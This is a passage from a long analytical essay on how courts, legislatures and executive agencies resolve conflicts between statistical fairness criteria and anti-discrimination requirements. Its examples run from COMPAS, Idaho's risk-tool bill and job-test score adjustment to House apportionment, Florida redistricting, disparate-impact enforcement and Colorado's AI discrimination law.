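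Her main legal argument is that Congress had already rejected this approach. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the Court held that section 2 banned only intentional discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 by banning practices that result in unequal opportunity, partly because legislators can nearly always offer a neutral reason for a map. The Court had also reaffirmed the old test in the Alabama case, *Allen v. Milligan*, only three years before *Callais*.

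The majority denies that plaintiffs must now prove intent, saying that a strong inference of it is enough. It also argues that if courts ignored the link between race and party, Democrats could use section 2 to attack partisan maps that federal courts have no power to review. That risk is real and justifies examining partisan claims carefully, but it does not explain why a partisan aim should defeat a claim about results. Kagan has the stronger case on the history of the 1982 amendment. The majority's better argument is the constitutional one, that a statute cannot authorize what equal protection forbids. Kagan defends Congress's power to ban discriminatory results but expressly leaves aside the other issues in the gerrymandering claim, so she does not explain what Louisiana should have done after the second court struck down its map.

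The decision in effect sets a new order of priority, with equal protection first, the state's lawful goals for its map second, and minority voters' opportunity to elect their preferred candidates third. Those lawful goals include partisan advantage, which no law requires a state to seek but which can now defeat a claim under a federal statute. By mid-May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), some states were considering or had adopted maps that eliminated majority-minority districts before that year's elections. Kagan predicted that Louisiana's older majority-Black district, which includes much of New Orleans, could be next.

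### Warnings about COMPAS

A court can also decline to choose which requirement gives way. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), less than two months after ProPublica published its findings. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to prison.

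Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, the score described groups rather than him personally, and it took his sex into account. He did not bring an equal protection claim, so the court did not have to decide whether COMPAS discriminated by race.

The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. It ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, though they may consider it when deciding other matters, such as whether an offender could live safely under supervision. They must also have other reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rely on group data, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's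 population, and that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.

The last warning alludes to unequal error rates without requiring that they be equal, and it gives judges no instructions. A judge could read it and change nothing. Lowering the scores of Black defendants to compensate would treat people differently by race, while trusting all scores a little less would reduce the tool's influence on everyone without making its errors more equal.

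The court came closer to taking a side when it considered sex. It accepted that including sex made the scores more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates. That reasoning favours calibration over ignoring group membership, but the court did not extend it to race. It therefore left Northpointe's choice of fairness criterion in place, with a warning.

### An admissions lottery before the Supreme Court

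A pending case may require the Supreme Court to choose more directly between statistical comparisons. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), about admission to four selective middle-school programmes in Maryland. The county's rules do not mention race, but a group of parents alleges that officials adopted them to reduce the number of Asian American pupils.

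*Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by the parents' lawyers Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), gives the parents' account. The county used to select pupils by grades, a reasoning test and teachers' recommendations. After consultants reported large racial disparities in 2016, it began to compare pupils with others at similar schools. At one science programme, the Asian American share of those invited fell from 45.6% over three years to 31.5% over the next three. During the pandemic the county switched to a lottery for pupils who scored above the 85th percentile on another test, again compared with pupils at similar schools. To enter the science lottery, pupils at the lowest-poverty schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, needed to reach the 93rd percentile countywide in mathematics, while those at the highest-poverty schools needed the 60th. No trial has tested these allegations,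 because the courts dismissed the challenge to the lottery before trial.

The appeals court rejected the disparate impact claim because the Asian American share of admitted pupils was not below the Asian American share of applicants. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are Asian American and there are 200 places. Asian American applicants win 90 places under the old rules and 64 under the new ones. They lose about 29% of their places, but they still receive 32% of all places while making up 30% of applicants. Under the court's test, they have suffered no disparate impact, so their case fails regardless of any evidence about the officials' motives.

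A group's share of places matches its share of applicants exactly when its admission rate equals the overall rate. The appeals court's test is therefore a version of demographic parity, which here protects a school board rather than the people accusing it of discrimination. The parents prefer to compare results before and after the change. Their figures on the 93rd and 60th percentiles imply a third comparison, between pupils with the same test score at different schools. As in Amsterdam, whether the policy appears discriminatory depends on the denominator used.

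Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the appeals court's approach would permit deliberate discrimination against successful minorities. He discloses that his wife was a lawyer for the plaintiffs in an earlier, similar case. His objection is convincing where officials set out to reduce one group's numbers, since they could deliberately take places from a group that does better than average and leave it without a remedy. But comparing results only with those under the old rules also has a weakness, because it treats the old distribution of places as the fair one.

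The parents' lawyers say that appeals courts disagree about the test. The First and Fourth Circuits, which include Massachusetts and Maryland, compare a group's share of admissions with its share of applicants. The Second and Third, which include New York and Pennsylvania, allow claims without that comparison. The Supreme Court limited its review to whether plaintiffs must prove that their group did worse than its share of applicants. Even if the parents win on that question, they will still have to connect the lottery to a discriminatory motive, which the trial court thought they had failed to do.

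The answer could affect other institutions that choose neutral rules with race in mind. If motive alone can support a constitutional claim, a public employer would face more legal risk when it picks the test with the smaller racial gap, as *Ricci* seems to allow, even if no group ends up below its share of applicants. The parents' brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the school board's on 19 January 2027. The Court has not yet scheduled the argument.

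## What do legislatures do when shown the conflict?

Unlike a court, a legislature that learns its requirements conflict can change them. It can drop one, as Idaho did. It can also choose which requirement prevails, as Congress has done in one field, or prescribe a formula, as Congress has done in another. It can also rank the requirements in advance. Florida has such a ranking, although its voters wrote it rather than its legislators.

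### Idaho drops its bias test

In February 2019, Idaho state representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, and state senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, proposed banning every pretrial risk tool until tests showed it was "free of bias". Unusually, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) defined the phrase. A tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people inside and outside protected classes, and its error rate had to be "balanced" between the two groups.

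Whether any tool could have passed depends on how one reads the bill's wording. If successful prediction means predictive parity, and balanced error means equal false positive and false negative rates, then by Chouldechova's theorem, wherever base rates differed between groups, the bill would have banned every tool that ever flagged anyone wrongly.

Successful prediction could also mean being right about the same share of people in each group. When base rates differ, a tool with the same error rates in both groups meets this test only if its false positive rate equals its false negative rate. In the running example, where the base rates are 50% and 20%, a tool with both rates at 30% would pass because it is right about 70% of each group. But Idaho could not then have used a tool designed to take extra care not to jail harmless people. A tool that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless people and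 missed 50% of the others in both groups would be illegal, because it would be wrong about 30% of group A and 18% of group B.

If both phrases refer to overall error, they do not conflict, because a tool that is right about 80% of a group is wrong about 20% of it. Courts tend to avoid this reading because it makes the second phrase redundant. It would also have allowed some very unequal tools. Suppose a tool flags everyone in group A who will have the outcome, plus 200 of the 500 harmless people, and flags nobody in group B. It is wrong about 20% of each group, even though it flags 40% of the harmless people in group A and none in group B.

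Chaney seems to have had false positives in mind. Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019) quotes him saying that the rate of error was "far lower for Caucasians". That fits the false positive rates in ProPublica's COMPAS table, which were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, but not the overall error rates of 33% and 36%. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* also presents the bill as a response to ProPublica's findings. What he meant by predicting successfully is less clear.

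The bill had a more basic problem because it did not say how much the rates could differ. Almost any tool would fail a literal requirement of "the same rate" by chance alone, especially in a county with few minority defendants. Counties might therefore have been unable to comply even under the reading that created no logical conflict.

#### The debate

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reconstructs the committee hearing. A computer science professor who supported the bill's transparency provisions explained to lawmakers that definitions of fairness conflict. Other objections did not concern the theorems. One witness asked who would decide whether a tool was free of bias and who would pay for the assessment. A lawmaker questioned ProPublica's objectivity. Some people could not see how one county's questionnaire, which had eight equally weighted questions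 and did not mention race, could be racially biased. The committee narrowly approved the bill.

A week later the House amended the bill, and the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended* (2019) no longer included the bias test. The House passed the new version 66–2. After further amendments, the Senate passed it 33–0, the House agreed 60–0, and the governor signed it on 28 March, according to the Idaho Legislature's bill history.

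Chaney (2019) writes in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the biggest resistance came when it emerged that nobody could show the risk assessment tools to be free of bias, so the bill would have eliminated them. He did not want that, because he hoped further research might produce better ones. But in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather lose the tools than use a biased system.

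His account is compatible with the theorem but doesn't depend on it. Counties that had never tested their tools could not have shown them to be unbiased under any definition. Kathy Griesmyer of the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that backed the bill, suspected a local reason. She told KTVB, in *Predicting risk*, that people had seen the bill as an attack on the questionnaire in Ada County, the state's largest. The professor's testimony may have helped defeat the bias test, but none of these accounts describes it as decisive.

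#### What survived

The final text, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), does not contain the word "bias". It makes public the documents and data used to build or validate a tool, lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated, and stops developers from withholding this material as a trade secret. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls it the first state law of its kind.

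A researcher could therefore use the law to find that a tool has unequal error rates, but nobody would have to do anything about it. The law has apparently been little used. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* mentions one successful records request by a national organisation and reports that Idaho groups were not actively working on the subject.

Five years later, the Idaho Supreme Court took up validation in *In Re* (2024). From January 2025, Idaho judges may consider only two approved tools, and may keep using them only if someone validates them locally within five years and every five years after that. The order contains nothing about fairness between groups, so whoever validates the tools can choose predictive parity, error-rate balance, or neither, which was roughly the situation in Idaho before Chaney's bill.

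### Congress picks a winner in job testing

Congress had faced the same statistical conflict three decades earlier, over a job test. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had led people to question the fairness of employment and college admission tests, and researchers spent the next decade trying to define a fair test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the results, several of which computer scientists later reinvented.

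In the 1960s, Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for one group. Her standard is close to calibration. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected from a group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Miconi later called the ratio of these two numbers harshness. Nancy Cole wanted people who would succeed to have equal chances of selection. Robert Linn described predictive parity, without advocating it, and Petersen and Novick described error-rate balance in 1976.

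Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in the outcome. He found that Thorndike's definition falls midway between two others, but warned that a compromise might satisfy nobody. He suggested that policymakers openly state how much they valued selecting members of a disadvantaged group, then look for the test that best served both that goal and job performance. The research largely stopped after 1976, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair.

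#### Scoring within groups

The US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, acted without such an agreement. It used the General Aptitude Test Battery, on which Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores. In 1981, with no public debate, it began ranking applicants only against others of their own group. For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both got a score of 70, the 70th percentile of their own group. Employers saw the percentile score but not the applicant's group.

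The Justice Department's civil rights chief, William Bradford Reynolds, considered this intentional racial discrimination. A panel of the National Academies then studied it and published the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). Its main chapter on the subject, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, illustrates the conflict with 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work:

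| | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| White, good worker | 11 | 60 |
| White, poor worker | 11 | 9 |
| Black, good worker | 8 | 8 |
| Black, poor worker | 24 | 5 |

The definitions from the 1970s give these results:

| Definition | Quantity compared | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linn | Share of those passing who were good workers | 87% | 62% |
| Cole | Share of good workers who passed | 85% | 50% |
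| Petersen and Novick | Cole's measure, and the share of poor workers who failed | 85% and 55% | 50% and 83% |
| Thorndike | People passing for each good worker | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The test was too generous to Black carpenters by Linn's measure, because those who passed were less likely to be good at the job, and much too harsh by Cole's, because half the good ones failed. The groups are small and the supervisors may have been biased, but the panel understood that better data would not remove the conflict. It stated that a test can be fair by both measures only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance. Policymakers had this clear explanation 27 years before the COMPAS dispute.

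The panel also worked out how large an adjustment Cole's kind of fairness requires. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores and r the correlation between score and performance, with scores and performance measured in standard deviations. If a given score predicts the same performance in each group, the gap in average performance is rm. That difference in performance explains r × rm of the score gap, which leaves a gap of (1 − r²)m between people who perform equally well. The panel estimated r at 0.3, so the required adjustment was 91% of the score gap, close to the 100% that scoring within groups removed. If r had been 0.9, the required adjustment would have been 19%.

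Because the test was a weak predictor of job performance, adjusting the scores did employers little harm. The panel calculated that if the service referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, it would refer about 4% of minority applicants. Scoring within groups raised that share to 20% and lowered the correlation between score and performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. The loss would matter more to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates for each job.

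The panel sided with able workers who failed the test. It recommended keeping some adjustment, arguing that a test's errors should not fall hardest on groups already burdened by discrimination. But it criticised the secrecy, and called it deceptive to give applicants their percentile without telling them whom they had been compared with. It also proposed a compromise: the service would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted scores. In the panel's example, an employer who asked for four candidates would see six. Nobody would lose a referral, but each applicant would compete with more people for the job.

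#### The 1991 ban

Congress rejected the recommendation. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII to ban adjusting employment test scores or using separate cut-offs by race. The provision, as codified in the U.S. Code (2011), also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of the tests on that basis.

Congress required identical scores to be treated identically, whatever the resulting predictive values and error rates. The ban therefore isn't a fairness criterion, though it looks like a victory for Cleary and Linn over Cole. It also forbids the higher pass mark for Black carpenters that an employer would have needed to make a pass mean the same thing for both groups.

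Congress also did not make unequal results lawful, so an employer that uses raw scores may still have to prove that the test is job related. The race-neutral remedies that remain are weaker. The panel examined one that refers people at random from among all those above a minimum score. This lost much of the test's predictive power and still left large disparities. Under another, adopted in a lawsuit settlement with the Golden Rule Insurance Company, test writers in Illinois chose questions on which racial gaps in scores were small. After three years the gap in results had shrunk only modestly.

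Officials also found practices that the ban still allowed. In *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), the Wisconsin Attorney General concluded that it did not prohibit "expanded certification", in which the state added candidates from under-represented groups to the list that hiring managers received. This lengthened the list without changing any scores, much as in the panel's compromise.

### Congress picks a formula for dividing seats

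A legislature can avoid arguing about criteria by enacting a procedure. Congress did this for the House of Representatives, whose seats it must divide among the states by population. A state's exact share is almost never a whole number, so Congress needs a method for rounding the shares while keeping the total fixed.

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that, with at least four states and enough seats, no method of allocating seats can guarantee two properties that both seem desirable. One is staying within quota, which means that each state gets its exact share rounded either up or down, so a share of 5.01 earns five or six seats. The other is avoiding the population paradox, in which a state whose population grows loses a seat to one whose population shrinks.

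A council with seven seats and four towns shows why. The table gives each town's population at two censuses, with its exact share of the seats in brackets. Alexander Hamilton's method rounds every share down and gives the leftover seats to the towns whose shares have the largest fractional parts. The method of equal proportions gives every town one seat, then repeatedly gives the next seat to the town with the largest value of population/√(n(n + 1)), where n is the number of seats it already has.

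| Town | First census | Hamilton | Equal proportions | Second census | Hamilton | Equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,010 (5.010) | 5 | 4 | 5,040 (3.991) | 4 | 3 |
| B | 670 (0.670) | 1 | 1 | 2,510 (1.988) | 2 | 2 |
| C | 665 (0.665) | 1 | 1 | 640 (0.507) | 0 | 1 |
| D | 655 (0.655) | 0 | 1 | 650 (0.515) | 1 | 1 |

Under Hamilton's method, A loses a seat after gaining 30 people, while D gains a seat after losing five. Equal proportions avoids this, but at the first census it gives A four seats when its share is 5.01 seats.

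Any method that stays within quota and never gives a smaller town more seats than a larger one will produce the same result. At the first census, A gets at least five seats, which leaves at most two for the other three towns, so D, the smallest, gets none. At the second census, A gets at most four seats and B at most two, which leaves at least one for C and D. D is now the larger of the two, so it gets at least one seat. A therefore loses a seat and D gains one.

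Congress had discovered a related anomaly long before anyone proved this. After the 1880 census, a Census Office clerk calculated that under Hamilton's method Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300. Congress eventually stopped using the method.

By 1941 the two serious options were equal proportions and major fractions, which rounds at the halfway point. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed equal proportions in 1929. With the 1940 census figures, the two methods differed over one seat. Equal proportions gave it to Arkansas, which reliably elected Democrats, and major fractions gave it to Michigan, where Republicans were stronger. Congress had a Democratic majority and chose equal proportions. The vote followed party lines except among Michigan's Democrats.

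The legislators had seen the result before they chose the formula, so their vote is poor evidence of what they thought was fair. The formula is easier to defend now than the way it was chosen, because it still applies automatically after each census and nobody in 1941 could have known which states it would favour in 1990.

#### Montana's lost seat

Montana lost one of its two House seats after the 1990 census. The average congressional district nationwide had 572,466 people. With one seat, Montana's district would have 803,655, or 231,189 more than the average. With two, each district would have about 401,828, or 170,638 fewer than the average. Montana argued that two seats came closer to equality, and a federal trial court agreed.

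The method of equal proportions measures the gap between district sizes by ratio. Montana's single district was 40% larger than the average district. With two seats, the average district would have been 42% larger than each of Montana's, so by this measure one seat brought Montana closer to the average.

In *Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the formula. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion seats among the states "according to their respective numbers", and the Court found no basis in it for preferring absolute differences to relative ones. Since no method could make districts equal across state lines, the Court deferred to a choice that Congress had made in good faith and applied consistently for 50 years.

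Balinski and Young's theorem concerns two properties that mathematicians find attractive, staying within quota and avoiding the population paradox. The Constitution guarantees each state a seat and limits the House to one member for every 30,000 people, but neither property was ever a legal requirement. Congress therefore faced a much easier choice than New Haven did in *Ricci*, where two bans in the same statute applied to the city. A legislature with two conflicting legal duties could still enact a formula, but it would have to repeal or amend whichever duty the formula violated.

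### Florida ranks its redistricting standards

In 2010, about 63% of Florida's voters approved constitutional amendments that put the standards for drawing districts into two tiers:

| Tier | Standards |
|---|---|
| One | No intent to favour or disfavour a party or incumbent |
| | No denial of equal opportunity to racial or language minorities, and no reduction in their ability to elect the representatives they choose |
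| | Contiguous districts |
| Two | Populations as nearly equal as practicable |
| | Compact districts |
| | Existing political and geographical boundaries, where feasible |

Standards in the second tier give way if they conflict with the first tier or with federal law. This rule settled a dispute in 2015, when the Florida Supreme Court ordered the legislature to redraw a northern district. The new district ran about 200 miles, from Jacksonville to beyond Tallahassee. It was not compact, but compactness was in the second tier, and the district let Black voters keep electing a candidate of their choice.

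The amendments expressly do not rank the standards within a tier. Suppose a map-maker can draw either a tidy square that cuts through three counties or a ragged shape that follows their borders. The text does not determine whether compactness or respect for boundaries takes priority. The phrase "where feasible" makes the boundary standard slightly weaker, but the text doesn't define what is feasible. The legislature chooses between the standards when it draws the map, and a court reviews that choice if somebody sues.

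The amendments also have no rule for a conflict between the first tier and federal law, since the clause about yielding to federal law applies only to the second tier. That conflict arose in 2022, when Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the legislature's map and secured one that broke up the long northern district. Voting rights groups sued because the new map plainly reduced Black voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates.

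In July 2025 the Florida Supreme Court upheld the map 5–1. The majority reasoned that the federal guarantee of equal protection outranks the state's ban on reducing minority voting power, and that race would have been the predominant reason for drawing a district like the old one. The challengers had to show that the legislature could satisfy both requirements, and they had not. The court left the state ban in force, but Justice Jorge Labarga, dissenting, feared that the majority's reasoning could make it unenforceable. Nine months later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Callais*, which makes race-conscious districts even harder to defend.

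The two tiers therefore helped with the conflict their drafters expected, between minority representation and compactness, but not with a conflict between the top tier and a higher law. The drafters could not have ranked their own standard above the federal Constitution, but they could have specified what a map-maker should do if the two conflicted, such as preserving as much minority voting power as federal law allows.

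Florida's ranking of redistricting standards came from a citizens' initiative, which is not surprising because a ranking takes discretion away from whoever draws the maps. The state's legislators proposed a rival amendment that would have weakened the standards, but the state supreme court removed it from the ballot as misleading.

### Why legislatures leave conflicts in place

Many laws about bias in risk tools do not choose a fairness criterion or rank the alternatives. A California statute aims to reduce bias by gender, race and ethnicity, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes the statute's main duties as regular validation and disclosure. Before California's bail reform, which voters rejected in 2020, the legislature also paid for pilot projects meant to "assess any bias". *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out that the reform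 split responsibility for the tools between a statewide judicial body and local courts, which left open how anyone would measure fairness.

A purer example is the Colorado General Assembly's 2019 *House Committee of Reference Amendment*, which would have required pretrial tools to "maximize accuracy" and to "statistically minimize bias". An engineer cannot optimize for both without a weight or a priority, and the amendment's wording specifies neither.

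One explanation is that legislatures lack information. The Idaho bill's drafters had little technical help, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*. When a legislature votes, it may not know whether base rates differ or how well a tool predicts, so two requirements can look compatible until someone collects the data. Lawmakers may also lack an expert consensus to follow, as Congress did in the dispute over job tests.

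A less innocent explanation is that legislators keep the text vague so that the bill can pass. If half of a majority wants predictive parity and the other half wants error-rate balance, a bill that names either one may fail, but both halves can vote for a bill against "bias". Each side can expect the courts or an agency to adopt its reading later. Vague text also lets legislators avoid blame for whichever requirement gives way.

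The Idaho case supports part of this argument. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* concludes that removing the bias test let lawmakers agree on a policy while they still disagreed about whether there was a problem. But they got their near-unanimous vote by leaving bias out entirely rather than addressing it vaguely. A ban on biased tools that didn't define "biased" would still have threatened the counties' questionnaires and might have met the same opposition.

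Vague wording alone is weak evidence that anyone intended it. The evidence is stronger when legislators have a clearer version and replace it, and Congress did something close to this with disparate impact. In 1990 it passed a civil rights bill that defined "business necessity", the employer's defence in disparate-impact cases. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill, arguing that it would lead employers to adopt quotas, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

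The 1991 Act, which Bush signed, has no such definition. Its stated purposes, in the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, include codifying the concept as the Supreme Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* (1989), a ruling that had made these cases easier for employers to win. Those earlier decisions had described the standard in several ways, some stricter than others. Supporters of strict and lenient tests could each find a case that supported their view, and the Senate passed the bill 93 to 5.

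Other things had changed between the two votes, including the limits on damages, so the missing definition may not be why the bill succeeded. Still, Congress made an effort to keep the question open. The Act lets courts treat only one short memorandum as legislative history on business necessity, and that memorandum refers them back to *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*, in almost the same words as the Act.

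## Can the executive branch settle the conflict?

The executive branch has to carry out the laws as they stand, even when it cannot carry out all of them. It cannot repeal a requirement, as a legislature can, or wait for somebody to sue, as a court does. But it decides which laws to enforce, so it can change which requirement gives way without anyone amending a statute.

### The debt limit

Congress decides how much the US government must spend, what taxes it may collect, and how much it may owe. Suppose spending laws require the Treasury to pay out $100 billion this month, tax laws bring in $80 billion, the Treasury has no spare cash, and the debt limit lets it borrow another $5 billion. The president can lawfully raise $85 billion but must spend $100 billion. The government has to pay out $15 billion less than the law requires, collect $15 billion more than it allows, or borrow $15 billion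 more than it allows. The laws form a minimal conflicting set, because the government could obey any two of them by ignoring the third.

In *How to Choose the Least Unconstitutional Option* (2012), the law professors Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf argue that each option would take a power the Constitution gives to Congress. They propose that the president choose the one that takes the least power from Congress, does the least other harm, and is easiest for others to undo. They conclude that the president should borrow.

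For example, suppose the $100 billion is divided among ten programmes of $10 billion each. A president who cancels one programme and half of another has 90 ways to do it, each hurting different people. Raising taxes involves similar choices. Borrowing requires only one figure, the amount to borrow, which follows from the tax and spending laws. Congress could also approve the extra debt later or raise taxes to repay it, but it could not undo the harm to a pensioner who had gone a month without income.

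A uniform 15% cut would also leave the president little discretion. But it would reduce interest payments on existing debt, so the United States would default unless the president spared bondholders and cut everything else by more.

The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 2011, in *A Ceiling We Can't Wish Away*, that only Congress may borrow on the nation's credit. He asked why a president who could take over that power to avoid a default could not also take over the power to tax. This is a good argument against a president who has a lawful alternative, but it is weaker when every option takes a power from Congress, and in 2023 Tribe changed his mind for roughly that reason. Borrowing above the limit might also do more harm than Buchanan and Dorf's argument assumes, because investors who doubt that a court would enforce the bonds might demand high interest on them.

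The president might also pay every bill late rather than refuse any. According to a 2012 report by the Treasury's inspector general, officials considered this the least harmful option during the 2011 standoff. But in the example the unpaid bills would reach $115 billion after six months, more than a month's spending, so delay only helps if Congress acts soon. So far Congress has always raised or suspended the limit before a president had to choose.

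### Deciding which ban to enforce

The executive can favour one requirement over another less dramatically through enforcement policy, as with Title VII's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Suppose an employer's promotion test has a racial gap in its results. The employer thinks keeping the test carries a 30% risk of a disparate-impact suit and replacing it carries a 20% risk of a disparate-treatment suit. If either suit would cost $1 million, replacing the test has the lower expected cost. Now suppose federal agencies stop bringing disparate-impact cases and start looking for employers that change tests because of race. The risk from keeping the test falls to 10% and the risk from replacing it rises to 30%, so the employer keeps the test. The change in enforcement has made the ban on disparate impact give way without any change to the statute.

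President Trump began such a change in April 2025 with an executive order that directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints.

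The agency had already asked a court to let it drop a case against Sheetz, a chain of convenience stores. It had alleged that the company's criminal record checks excluded 14.5% of Black applicants, nearly twice the rate for white applicants, which was under 8%. On those figures, the share of Black applicants who passed was still about 93% of the white share, well above the four-fifths guideline. On 8 October 2026, the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 advice to employers on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

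The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, which the Justice Department called unconstitutional in June. The agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, also announced in August 2026 that it would stop bringing discrimination cases without proof of discriminatory intent. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency now thinks such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies take race into account. This reverses its recent practice. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency alleged that the company's facial recognition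 system harmed Black, Asian, Latino and female customers in particular, and it treated the failure to test the system's accuracy as an unfair practice.

#### What the agencies cannot change

Neither a president nor an agency can remove disparate-impact liability from Title VII, and the statute lets workers sue. They must first complain to the EEOC, but if it closes the complaint, they have 90 days to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), for example, a federal judge in California allowed a disparate-impact claim against the software company Workday to proceed. The plaintiff had been turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation.

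Private suits only partly replace the EEOC's work. The EEOC can investigate an employer before anyone has complained and demand its records on all applicants. A rejected applicant usually knows only about their own rejection and needs a lawyer willing to take the case without knowing whether they will find a pattern.

Under other laws, private lawsuits cannot replace agency enforcement. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. Its ban on disparate impact came from agency regulations, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce them. So when the Justice Department repealed its own regulations in December 2025, it removed the ban for the organisations they covered. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act either, so once the FTC stops treating disparate impact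 as an unfair practice, nobody else can use the Act to challenge it.

The executive's power to settle the conflict depends heavily on who else can enforce the requirement it opposes. Even if nobody else can, the next administration may reverse the policy, so an employer that keeps a doubtful test for ten years has to consider more than one president's priorities.

### Colorado's two laws

States can also keep a requirement that federal agencies have stopped enforcing. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The law required the developers of these systems and the businesses that use them to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined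 this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic.

Colorado's definition therefore included both kinds of discrimination, but it set no fairness metric and gave no rule for cases where reducing one increased the risk of the other. The law also required companies to take care, not to achieve a particular result. A company whose hiring tool passed 50% of one group and 80% of another could have defended itself by showing how it had tested the tool and why the remaining gap was justified. The legislature later postponed the start date from February to June 2026.

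In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought a single national policy on AI. It cited the Colorado law as one that might "force AI models to produce false results". The order directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. It also called for a federal bill to override conflicting state laws.

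xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued over the Colorado law in April 2026. The state then replaced the law before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the replacement, SB 26-189, to 14 May and gives companies until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The fullest account of the new text comes from three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026). EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Set beside the old law, the new one looks like this:

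| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions |
| Discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent it | When someone sues under existing state discrimination law, the Act divides the fault between developer and user |
| Information | Documentation, notices, risk management and yearly impact assessments | Developers' documentation and notices to the people affected |
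| Private suits | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |

Under the new law, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer used a shift-scheduling tool to decide whom to dismiss, the tool's developer would probably not share liability, but it might if it had sold the tool for that purpose. In that case, the developer would still have a reason to reduce disparities, but how strong a reason would depend on what Colorado's other discrimination laws prohibit.

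### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026, the FTC published a proposed version of the statement the president had ordered. The FTC reasons that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give users the best and most accurate output possible. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving consumers, in violation of section 5 of the FTC Act. The statement's examples of such goals include "equity" and correcting supposed historical injustices. Honest errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception, but misrepresenting how often they occur might.

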